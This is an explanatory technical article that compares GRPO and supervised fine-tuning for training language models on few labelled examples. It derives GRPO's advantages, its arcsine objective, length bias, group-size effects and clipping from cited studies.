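# GRPO versus supervised fine-tuning when labelled data is scarce

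## What do GRPO and SFT learn from, and which labels are scarce?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are two ways to train a language model further after its initial training on large amounts of text. SFT trains the model to reproduce supplied responses. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Practitioners often recommend GRPO when labelled examples are few. That advice is hard to judge without first defining a label, because the label for one example may be a short answer in GRPO but a full worked solution in SFT.

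### One arithmetic problem, two training signals

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning such a rule for choosing the next action is a policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product over its tokens:

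$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Both methods start from a base model, meaning the model before this fine-tuning, and adjust $\theta$ to make some responses more probable.

Take the prompt "A box holds 12 pencils. Mia buys 7 boxes and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left?" SFT needs a demonstration, a full response to imitate, such as "12 × 7 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79. The answer is 79." With $y^*$ for the demonstration and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set beside the reinforcement-learning objective:

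$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^*)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Every token of the demonstration is a target. Suppose the model gives most of them a probability of 0.9 but gives "84" only 0.2. An easy token then adds $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ to the loss and "84" adds $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$, so training corrects the multiplication most strongly. The loss gives no credit to other correct responses, such as a solution that works out 7 × 10 and 7 × 2 separately and also arrives at 79. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the demonstration's probability lowers the combined probability of all other responses.

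Reinforcement learning can do without the demonstration. The model samples a response of its own, a rollout, and a verifier (a program or model that scores responses) returns a reward $r(x,y)$. The aim is to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

For the pencil problem, the verifier could compare the last number in the rollout with the stored answer, 79, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. $J$ for this prompt is the probability that the model answers 79. Four rollouts ending in 79, 89, 79 and 84 give an estimate of one half for $J$. When a correctness check supplies the reward, researchers call the setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

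A verifier of this kind has no derivative to pass back to the model. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the usual way round the difficulty. The identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns the gradient of $J$ into an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

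If the update used the raw rewards of 1 and 0, it would make the two rollouts that ended in 79 more likely, and the other two would have no effect. GRPO replaces the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how a rollout scored against the others in its group, so the update also makes the wrong rollouts less likely. The reward covers the whole rollout, so if two mistakes cancel and the model still writes 79, that rollout gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

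The SFT gradient also contains the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Jiang and colleagues rewrite it as a reinforcement-learning gradient whose reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the exact demonstration and zero for every other response. The methods therefore differ in where the training text comes from and how heavily they weight each piece of it. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains on samples from the current policy, while SFT ordinarily trains on a fixed dataset that a person or another model wrote.

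On-policy training requires that the model sometimes succeed. A common measure of this is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts solves. A model that solves a given problem one time in ten has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports using sixteen attempts per question to train a reasoning model with GRPO.

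### Four things that go by the name of labelled data

The pencil problem can reach a training run in several states of preparation, and the two methods can do different things with each.

| Supervision available | For the pencil problem | Use in SFT | Use in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | The question | None until a person or model writes responses | None until something can score rollouts |
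| Prompts with answer labels | The question and "79" | Imitate the bare answer, without reasoning | Reward rollouts that end in 79 |
| Prompts with demonstrations | The question and a worked solution | Imitate the whole solution | Extract the 79 as an answer label; the reasoning goes unused |
| A verifier that needs no stored answer | The question and a program that checks the result by its own calculation | Filter the model's own rollouts, then imitate those that pass | Reward rollouts that pass |

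The mathematics portion of the reinforcement-learning data in *DeepSeek-R1* consists of 26,000 questions, each labelled with a reference answer. The model received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. For programming problems, the verifier ran the model's code against test cases.

Checking code with test cases requires no stored solution, but someone still has to produce the tests for each problem. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two competition sites whose original tests were not public, and had a language model write programs to generate candidate tests. It discarded tests that rejected known correct submissions, then selected those that caught known wrong ones. Building the verifier therefore still took labelling work and relied on an archive of human submissions.

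Labels are hardly scarce in games where a program can produce or check answers. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and on General Points, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A short program can deal new hands of General Points and check any attempt at them. Demonstrations were also easy to produce for Sokoban, where a breadth-first search solved the puzzles and yielded 3,981 pairs of a position and a correct move. Labels are scarce where an expert must work out each answer and no program can check an attempt without it, as in much of medicine or law.

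The table's last row also shows that a verifier is useful for both methods. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates rollouts, the verifier discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Comparing GRPO with a verifier to SFT on only a few fixed demonstrations therefore changes both the supervision and the algorithm.

### What a hundred examples contain

A hundred answer labels like "79" come to a few hundred tokens. The mathematics demonstrations for a later SFT stage of *DeepSeek-R1* averaged 6,094 tokens, so a hundred of them come to about 609,000. But length is a poor measure of the effort needed to produce them. DeepSeek sampled that reasoning from a model it had already trained with reinforcement learning and kept the correct responses, which takes computing time but few expert hours. Lin and colleagues did much the same for their written-reasoning demonstrations.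 They first trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on each task with reinforcement learning, then sampled 16 responses per prompt and discarded the incorrect ones. SFT on such data relies on a teacher model and a verifier, so its results provide little evidence of what SFT can do with a hundred solutions written by hand.

Reinforcement learning can also get most of its supervision from outside the training records. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, gives an example about a company's security policy. Each training record holds a question, a verdict of "yes", "no" or "needs review", and a sentence of explanation. Half the reward comes from an exact match on the verdict. For the other half, a second language model grades the explanation, and its instructions contain the entire policy document, a scoring scale and eight sample answers with their scores.

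SFT seems to have the advantage when we count information instead of examples. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, argues that supervised learning provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while policy-gradient methods provide a roughly constant amount per rollout, regardless of its length. With thousands of tokens per rollout, reinforcement learning therefore provides about a thousand times less information per token. In one of the company's experiments, 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each could supply at most 320,000 bits, assuming one bit per rollout. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same arithmetic and calls the success of reinforcement learning in language models puzzling.

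The arithmetic measures the information per rollout, but labels are the scarce resource here. A hundred labelled prompts with 16 rollouts each, over 50 passes through the dataset, produce 80,000 scored rollouts from the same hundred answers. Each rollout yields at most one bit, and many will teach the model nothing new. Still, a method that wastes computing time can use labels sparingly, which would suit a team with few labels and plenty of hardware.

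Thinking Machines made the calculation to explain why low-rank adaptation (LoRA) works so well while training few parameters. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two small matrices $A$ and $B$, so the model uses $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. Many small-data experiments rely on it. In Thinking Machines' reinforcement-learning runs, even the smallest version, with about 3 million trainable parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model, matched full fine-tuning. LoRA also matched it for SFT on small and medium-sized datasets. Using LoRA for both GRPO and SFT therefore need not favour either, provided the experimenters tune the learning rate. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning.

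### How GRPO acquired its reputation for small data

GRPO was developed to remove the critic from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), not to address scarce labels. PPO dates from 2017 and became the standard method for training assistants on human preferences. Its critic is a second network that predicts expected reward, which PPO uses as a baseline for judging each response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several rollouts for the same question as the baseline.

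That paper used plenty of data. DeepSeek first ran SFT on 776,000 examples, then ran GRPO on about 144,000 questions from the same collection, with 64 rollouts per question and a trained reward model as the verifier. GRPO raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. This is evidence that GRPO can improve a model further after SFT has already used the questions, but it doesn't show which method to choose when only a hundred questions are available.

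The small-data idea spread over the following year. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a research programme for "reinforcement fine-tuning", aimed at specialised tasks with answers that are easy to grade. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* explains that users would supply training data, validation data and a grader. DeepSeek-R1-Zero followed a month later, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it was trained using GRPO with no SFT stage. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The same paper describes reinforcement learning in general as "significantly lowering the annotation burden".

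R1-Zero used no demonstrations during fine-tuning, but it still received a lot of supervision. The run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the base model's pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning, which let the model generate plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A weaker base model trained with the same answer labels might not have generated any candidates worth selecting.

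Vendors then offered the method to customers with far less data. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reports that OpenAI opened the service to verified organisations on its o4-mini model. OpenAI advised them to start with several dozen to a few hundred examples. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* recommends the technique especially where labelled examples are limited. Its training records end with a reference answer instead of the full response that SFT records would have. OpenAI is now closing its service. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Anyone with a model and the hardware to train it can still use GRPO.

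### The claim and the terms of a fair test

The testable claim is that GRPO produces a policy that solves more unseen problems than SFT does when both use the same small set of labelled prompts. Both runs should start from the same base model. If SFT receives written reasoning, the comparison should state who or what wrote it and account for the training of any teacher model. If GRPO receives a verifier, the SFT results should include rejection-sampling fine-tuning with that verifier. The comparison should also report computing time, since thousands of rollouts can take far longer than a few passes over a hundred demonstrations. It should specify the measure of success too, because *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many attempts but did not improve pass@k.

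"The same labels" has two reasonable meanings. An experimenter can give both methods identical information, such as a hundred answer labels and one verifier, to isolate the effect of the algorithm. Or the experimenter can fix the annotation budget and spend it on the labels that suit each method, which may mean a hundred worked solutions for SFT and several hundred answers without solutions for GRPO. The second test is closer to the choice a team with a small budget faces, and GRPO could outperform SFT on it even if it does worse on the first.

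## How does GRPO turn a group of scored answers into an update?

GRPO compares each rollout with its group, the set of rollouts for the same prompt. The group size, $G$, is commonly 8 or 16.

### One step on the pencil problem

Return to Mia's pencils, where the correct answer is 79, and let the model write eight rollouts. The verifier finds 79 at the end of two of them and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean $\mu$ is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards:

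$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the rollout's advantage. Each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO assigns that number to every token of the rollout, from the first multiplication to the full stop. Leaving aside a correction for length, the gradient for this prompt is

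$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The optimiser moves the weights along the average of $g$ over all prompts in the batch. The model then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek's published loss also includes clipping and a KL penalty, neither of which affects the advantages. Clipping limits how much a change in a token's probability can add to the update, and the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model.

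With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on the share of correct rollouts, $\hat p = k/G$, where $k$ is the number correct. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the short derivation. A share $\hat p$ of the rewards lies $1-\hat p$ above the mean and the rest lie $\hat p$ below it. Averaging the squared distances and simplifying gives

$$\sigma^2 = \hat p(1-\hat p)$$

Dividing $1-\hat p$ and $-\hat p$ by $\sigma$ gives the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts:

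$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 |

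The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. When all eight rollouts get the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the update, which becomes a serious problem when prompts are few. To avoid dividing zero by zero in this case, implementations add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group. Some code also uses the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) writes with an extra factor of $\sqrt{G/(G-1)}$. With eight rollouts, this shrinks the advantages from +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54.

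A large advantage for one rollout does not mean a large update for the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the gradient above equals

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average values of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the correct and the wrong rollouts. The correct rollouts make up a share $\hat p$ of the group, and $\hat p A^+ = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = \sigma$. The wrong ones work out the same way with the opposite sign. The last column of the table therefore also gives the strength of the whole group's push. A lone correct rollout gets +2.65, but its group pushes with strength 0.33, against 0.50 for an even split.

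### What the baseline does

Subtracting a baseline, here the group's mean reward, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Shen and colleagues show why. For any fixed number $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one.

The baseline does, however, change the variance of the gradient estimates. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy solves the prompt, and suppose that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ has about the same average squared length for correct and wrong rollouts. The average squared length of one rollout's contribution is then proportional to $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2]$, which is smallest at $b=p$. This quantity is $p$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)$ with the mean as baseline. For a prompt the model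 solves 90% of the time, it falls tenfold, from 0.9 to 0.09. For one it solves 10% of the time, it falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. Because the expected gradient stays the same, the whole reduction is in variance. The benefit is therefore greatest on prompts the model usually solves, where raw rewards would push up nearly every rollout. The equal-length assumption is rough, though, and the mean can be a poor baseline when the rare wrong rollouts have much larger gradients than the correct ones.

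There is a small flaw in GRPO's version. The group mean includes the reward of the rollout under judgement, so it is not a fixed number from that rollout's point of view. The leave-one-out method, usually abbreviated RLOO, avoids this by averaging only the other $G-1$ rewards. The flaw turns out to be harmless. With $b_i$ for the leave-one-out baseline, Bay and Yearick show that

$$r_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

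In the pencil example, a correct rollout has one success among the other seven. Its leave-one-out difference is $1 - 1/7 = 6/7$, and seven eighths of that is 0.75, the difference GRPO obtained. A slightly higher learning rate for GRPO would offset this factor, so the two methods differ only in GRPO's next step, dividing by the standard deviation.

### Life without a critic

According to Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO needs three sets of weights (the policy, the reference model and the critic), while GRPO needs only the first two. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, a set of weights takes 14 gigabytes. Dropping the critic saves more memory than that, because PPO trains the critic and must also store its gradients and the optimiser's running averages. However, GRPO often uses more computing time for sampling, since Lambert notes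 that it often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO does.

A critic also has to be trained, and a hundred prompts would provide little data for that, whereas the group mean needs no training. DeepSeek, the company that invented GRPO, made an early claim in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the method improves benchmark results especially where SFT data are limited.

Because GRPO has no critic, it assigns credit less precisely. A critic can estimate the chance of success after every token. Suppose it predicts 0.6 once the model has written "12 × 7 =" and 0.05 once the model has added "74". In the simplest form of the calculation, the advantage of "74" is the change in the prediction, −0.55, and the tokens before the mistake aren't penalised for it. GRPO gives "12 × 7 =" the same −0.58 as the mistake that follows. But the critic's advantages are only as accurate as its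 predictions. Shen and colleagues note that estimates relying on an imperfect critic are less noisy than estimates from complete rollouts, but may have a bias that complete rollouts avoid.

Cancellation within the group recovers some of the lost detail. If all eight rollouts open with "12 × 7 =", the gradient for those tokens is identical in each of them. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the contributions cancel, apart from differences in how the loss weights long and short rollouts. The net update begins at the token where the rollouts diverge. After that point the contributions don't cancel as fully, and a sound sentence that follows a mistake is still penalised.

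*Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each token's update changed the likelihood of correct responses. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, most tokens had almost no influence, and a small subset accounted for most of the effect. Training with the advantage of all other tokens set to zero worked about as well as ordinary GRPO. Giving credit to thousands of irrelevant tokens therefore seems to do little damage, but miscrediting an influential one may do more, because both correct and wrong rollouts contained some influential tokens that raised the likelihood of correct responses and others that lowered it.

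*DeepSeekMath* also tried to restore finer credit by using a trained reward model to score every reasoning step. In this variant, a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on. However, training a model to judge individual steps is demanding when even final answers are scarce.

### What dividing by the standard deviation optimises

Subtracting the mean leaves the objective alone, but the division changes it. In a very large group, $\mu$ approaches $p$ and $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected update is then

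$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(r-p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

The middle step uses the policy-gradient identity, $\nabla_\theta p = \mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, and the fact that the baseline term averages to zero. The last step uses the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Leave-one-out training performs gradient ascent on the success rate $p$, averaged over prompts, while GRPO performs it on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

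*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives this derivation. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) reaches the same result and specifies that the trainer must ignore the KL penalty and make only one update per batch of rollouts, so that clipping never takes effect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives another proof and cautions that real groups provide only noisy estimates of $p$ and $\sigma$.

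GRPO weights a small gain in a prompt's success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time, so an extra percentage point counts more than twice as much on a very hard or very easy prompt as on one in the middle. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias and removes it in a modified method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), by not dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

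Extreme prompts don't dominate training despite their higher weight, because their success rates respond less to each update. Bay and Yearick estimated the combined effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with solve rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% supplied 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with a group size of 8, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

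The gap shrinks at that size because a small group cannot produce the extreme weights. Davis and Recht also give the exact objective for a finite group. With eight rollouts, its weight on a gain in $p$ is about 1.9 at a 50% success rate and 2.5 at 5%. As $p$ falls towards zero, the weight levels off at $\sqrt 7 \approx 2.65$, the advantage of a lone correct rollout, whereas the large-group formula goes to infinity. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes the same limit geometrically. Measured along the arcsine scale, GRPO gives equal weight to gains on every prompt except within about $1/\sqrt G$ of either end, where the weight falls.

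Rejection-sampling fine-tuning fits the same framework. Davis and Recht show that its objective is close to $\log p$ when the model generates fresh rollouts at every step and SFT averages over the correct ones for each prompt. This gives each prompt a weight of $1/p$, which is 20 at a 5% success rate and barely above 1 at 95%. With eight rollouts, the weight at 5% drops to about 6.7. SFT on a model's own correct answers thus focuses more on difficult prompts than GRPO does, provided the model produces at least one correct answer, and gives relatively little weight to easy ones.

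It is unclear which weighting is best. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain $p$. All of them reach their maximum when the model solves every training prompt with certainty, and with only one prompt they are equivalent. A large model can probably learn a few hundred training prompts under any of them, so the choice would mainly affect the order in which it learns them. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the solve rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. But the simulated policy had a separate parameter for each prompt, so learning one prompt could not affect another. The simulation therefore does not test generalisation, which is the main purpose of training on a small dataset.

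When rewards are graded, dividing by the standard deviation can give a small, possibly arbitrary difference in score as much weight as a large one. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, trained with only two rollouts per prompt, scored by a reward model. In a group of two, any two different scores become advantages of +1 and −1, whether the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.71 and 0.70. Rane and colleagues set a minimum standard deviation, which keeps the tiniest differences from counting in full. The problem is worth checking for with any grader that awards partial credit.

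### Long answers and the averaging of the loss

The gradient given earlier for the pencil problem omits one factor in the original loss. *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over the group:

$$g = \sum_{i,t}\frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where the sum covers each token $t$ of each rollout $i$, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. Consider two wrong rollouts with an advantage of −0.58, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token of the short one carries a weight of −0.0058 and each token of the long one only −0.00058. The model can soften the penalty for a wrong answer by rambling. Among correct rollouts the effect reverses, and short ones get the stronger push per token.

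*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this length bias and proposed dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length. Its experiment trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made incorrect answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, without hurting accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisors, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the length divisor, although that is the more natural explanation for a change in length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses also grew longer throughout training. Many readers took this as a sign of emerging reflection, but the length bias may account for part of it. Five open-source implementations of PPO use the same averaging, so the problem did not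 begin with GRPO.

Another fix is to average over all the tokens in the group together, as DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does. *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains that the tokens of a long response share one reward in GRPO, while every token of every response has equal weight in DAPO. If a group has one response of 100 tokens and another of 900, GRPO gives each response half the weight, while DAPO gives the longer one 90%.

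In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of averaging on Qwen3-8B. Token-level averaging learned faster and reached higher accuracy when training began from the pre-trained base model. When training began from the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, averaging within each rollout generally did better. A team that starts from an instruction-tuned model, as most teams with little data do, may therefore have no reason to switch to token-level averaging. Papers use the name GRPO for both losses, so a published GRPO result could come from either one. Deng and colleagues, for example, write the GRPO objective with the token-level average.

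### How many rollouts, and which normalisation?

Small groups make the advantages noisy. If the policy solves a prompt 25% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains exactly one correct rollout in 27% of cases, two in 31% and three in 21%. The same correct rollout would get an advantage of +2.65, +1.73 or +1.29 in these three cases, respectively.

Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the large-group gradient a group of a given size delivers on average. Eight rollouts deliver 93% at a success rate of 50% but only 54% at 5%. Reaching 95% of the gradient takes 11 rollouts at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. These numbers measure closeness to the arcsine objective, which nobody has shown to be the right target, so they don't by themselves justify large groups on hard prompts. The leave-one-out estimator has the correct expected gradient for $p$ at any group size from two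 upwards, so extra rollouts only reduce its noise.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of group size in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They started with a minimal method that used 32 prompts per step, one rollout per prompt and the raw reward in place of an advantage. They then added GRPO's advantage, calculated from eight rollouts, but trained on only one of them to keep the amount of training text the same. Finally, they trained on all the rollouts in groups of up to 64. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B. The training sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH, each had about 7,500 problems. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved in a single attempt.

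| Model and dataset | Before training | Raw reward | GRPO advantage, one rollout trained | 8 rollouts trained | 64 rollouts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Llama, MATH | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
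| OLMo, MATH | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The advantage on its own added between 0 and 0.10. Most of the improvement on GSM8K came from the raw reward, but the starting scores there are suspicious because a model that solves 22% of competition problems should not fail every grade-school problem. Much of the early gain probably came from learning the answer format that the verifier accepts. Going from 8 rollouts to 64 changed the scores by between −0.01 and +0.09. The simplest method failed on OLMo with MATH, and the refinements hardly helped there.

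Xie and colleagues also fixed the number of rollouts at 256 per step and varied how they divided them among prompts. In all six cases, 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each beat 256 prompts with one rollout each, by 0.01 to 0.16. This suits a small dataset, which could not supply 256 different prompts at every step.

The same study also found a way to compute the baseline with fewer new rollouts. The trainer can store old rollouts for each prompt and include their rewards when calculating the mean and standard deviation. One new rollout with seven stored ones did about as well as eight new ones. The stored rewards worked even though, with 7,500 prompts and 32 per step, more than 230 steps passed before a prompt returned. With a hundred prompts, each would return about every three steps, so the stored rollouts would come from a policy much closer to the current one. The study didn't test a dataset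 that small, but the method looks well suited to one.

Experiments on language models support GRPO's division by the standard deviation less than Bay and Yearick's simulation did. Liu and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on sets of 5,000 problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly uniform, so dividing by their very small standard deviation inflated the updates and destabilised training. Leaving out the division helped there but made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed more varied. The most reliable combination subtracted each group's mean but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All prompts in the batch then share one divisor, which keeps their relative weights the same as in Dr. GRPO while controlling the overall size of the update. The result on easy problems matters most for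 small datasets, because a model trained many times on the same hundred prompts soon solves most of them reliably.

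## What do clipping and the KL penalty do, and do they matter with few prompts?

Rollouts are slow to generate, so a GRPO trainer often makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly older version of the policy. Clipping limits the resulting errors. The KL penalty discourages the policy's slower drift away from a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from.

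### The full objective

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the rollouts. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, the probability ratio is

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

A ratio of 1.5 means that the token is now 50% more likely than when the model sampled it. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i,t}\frac{m_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\right]$$

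where the sum runs over every token of every rollout in the group, and each token contributes

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,k_{i,t}$$

The clipping limit $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2, so the clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2. The last term is the KL penalty, where $k_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model at that token and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

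The ratio corrects for the rollouts having come from an older version of the model, a technique that Shen and colleagues trace to importance sampling. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.2 when the model wrote the rollouts and has 0.3 now. It appears in the stored rollouts only two thirds as often as it would in new ones, so the ratio gives it a weight of 1.5 to compensate. As the current policy moves away from the old one, a few tokens get extreme weights and the estimate becomes very noisy, so the objective needs a limit.

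The next table lists the possible cases for a group in which half the rollouts are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

| Ratio | Advantage | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the token's probability |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
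| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the token's probability |

If a token's ratio is 1.5 and its advantage is positive, the objective replaces the ratio with the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. If the ratio is 1.5 but the advantage is negative, a token from a wrong rollout has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of updates for other rollouts. That token keeps its gradient, which lowers its probability again. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only after its probability has moved by more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours.

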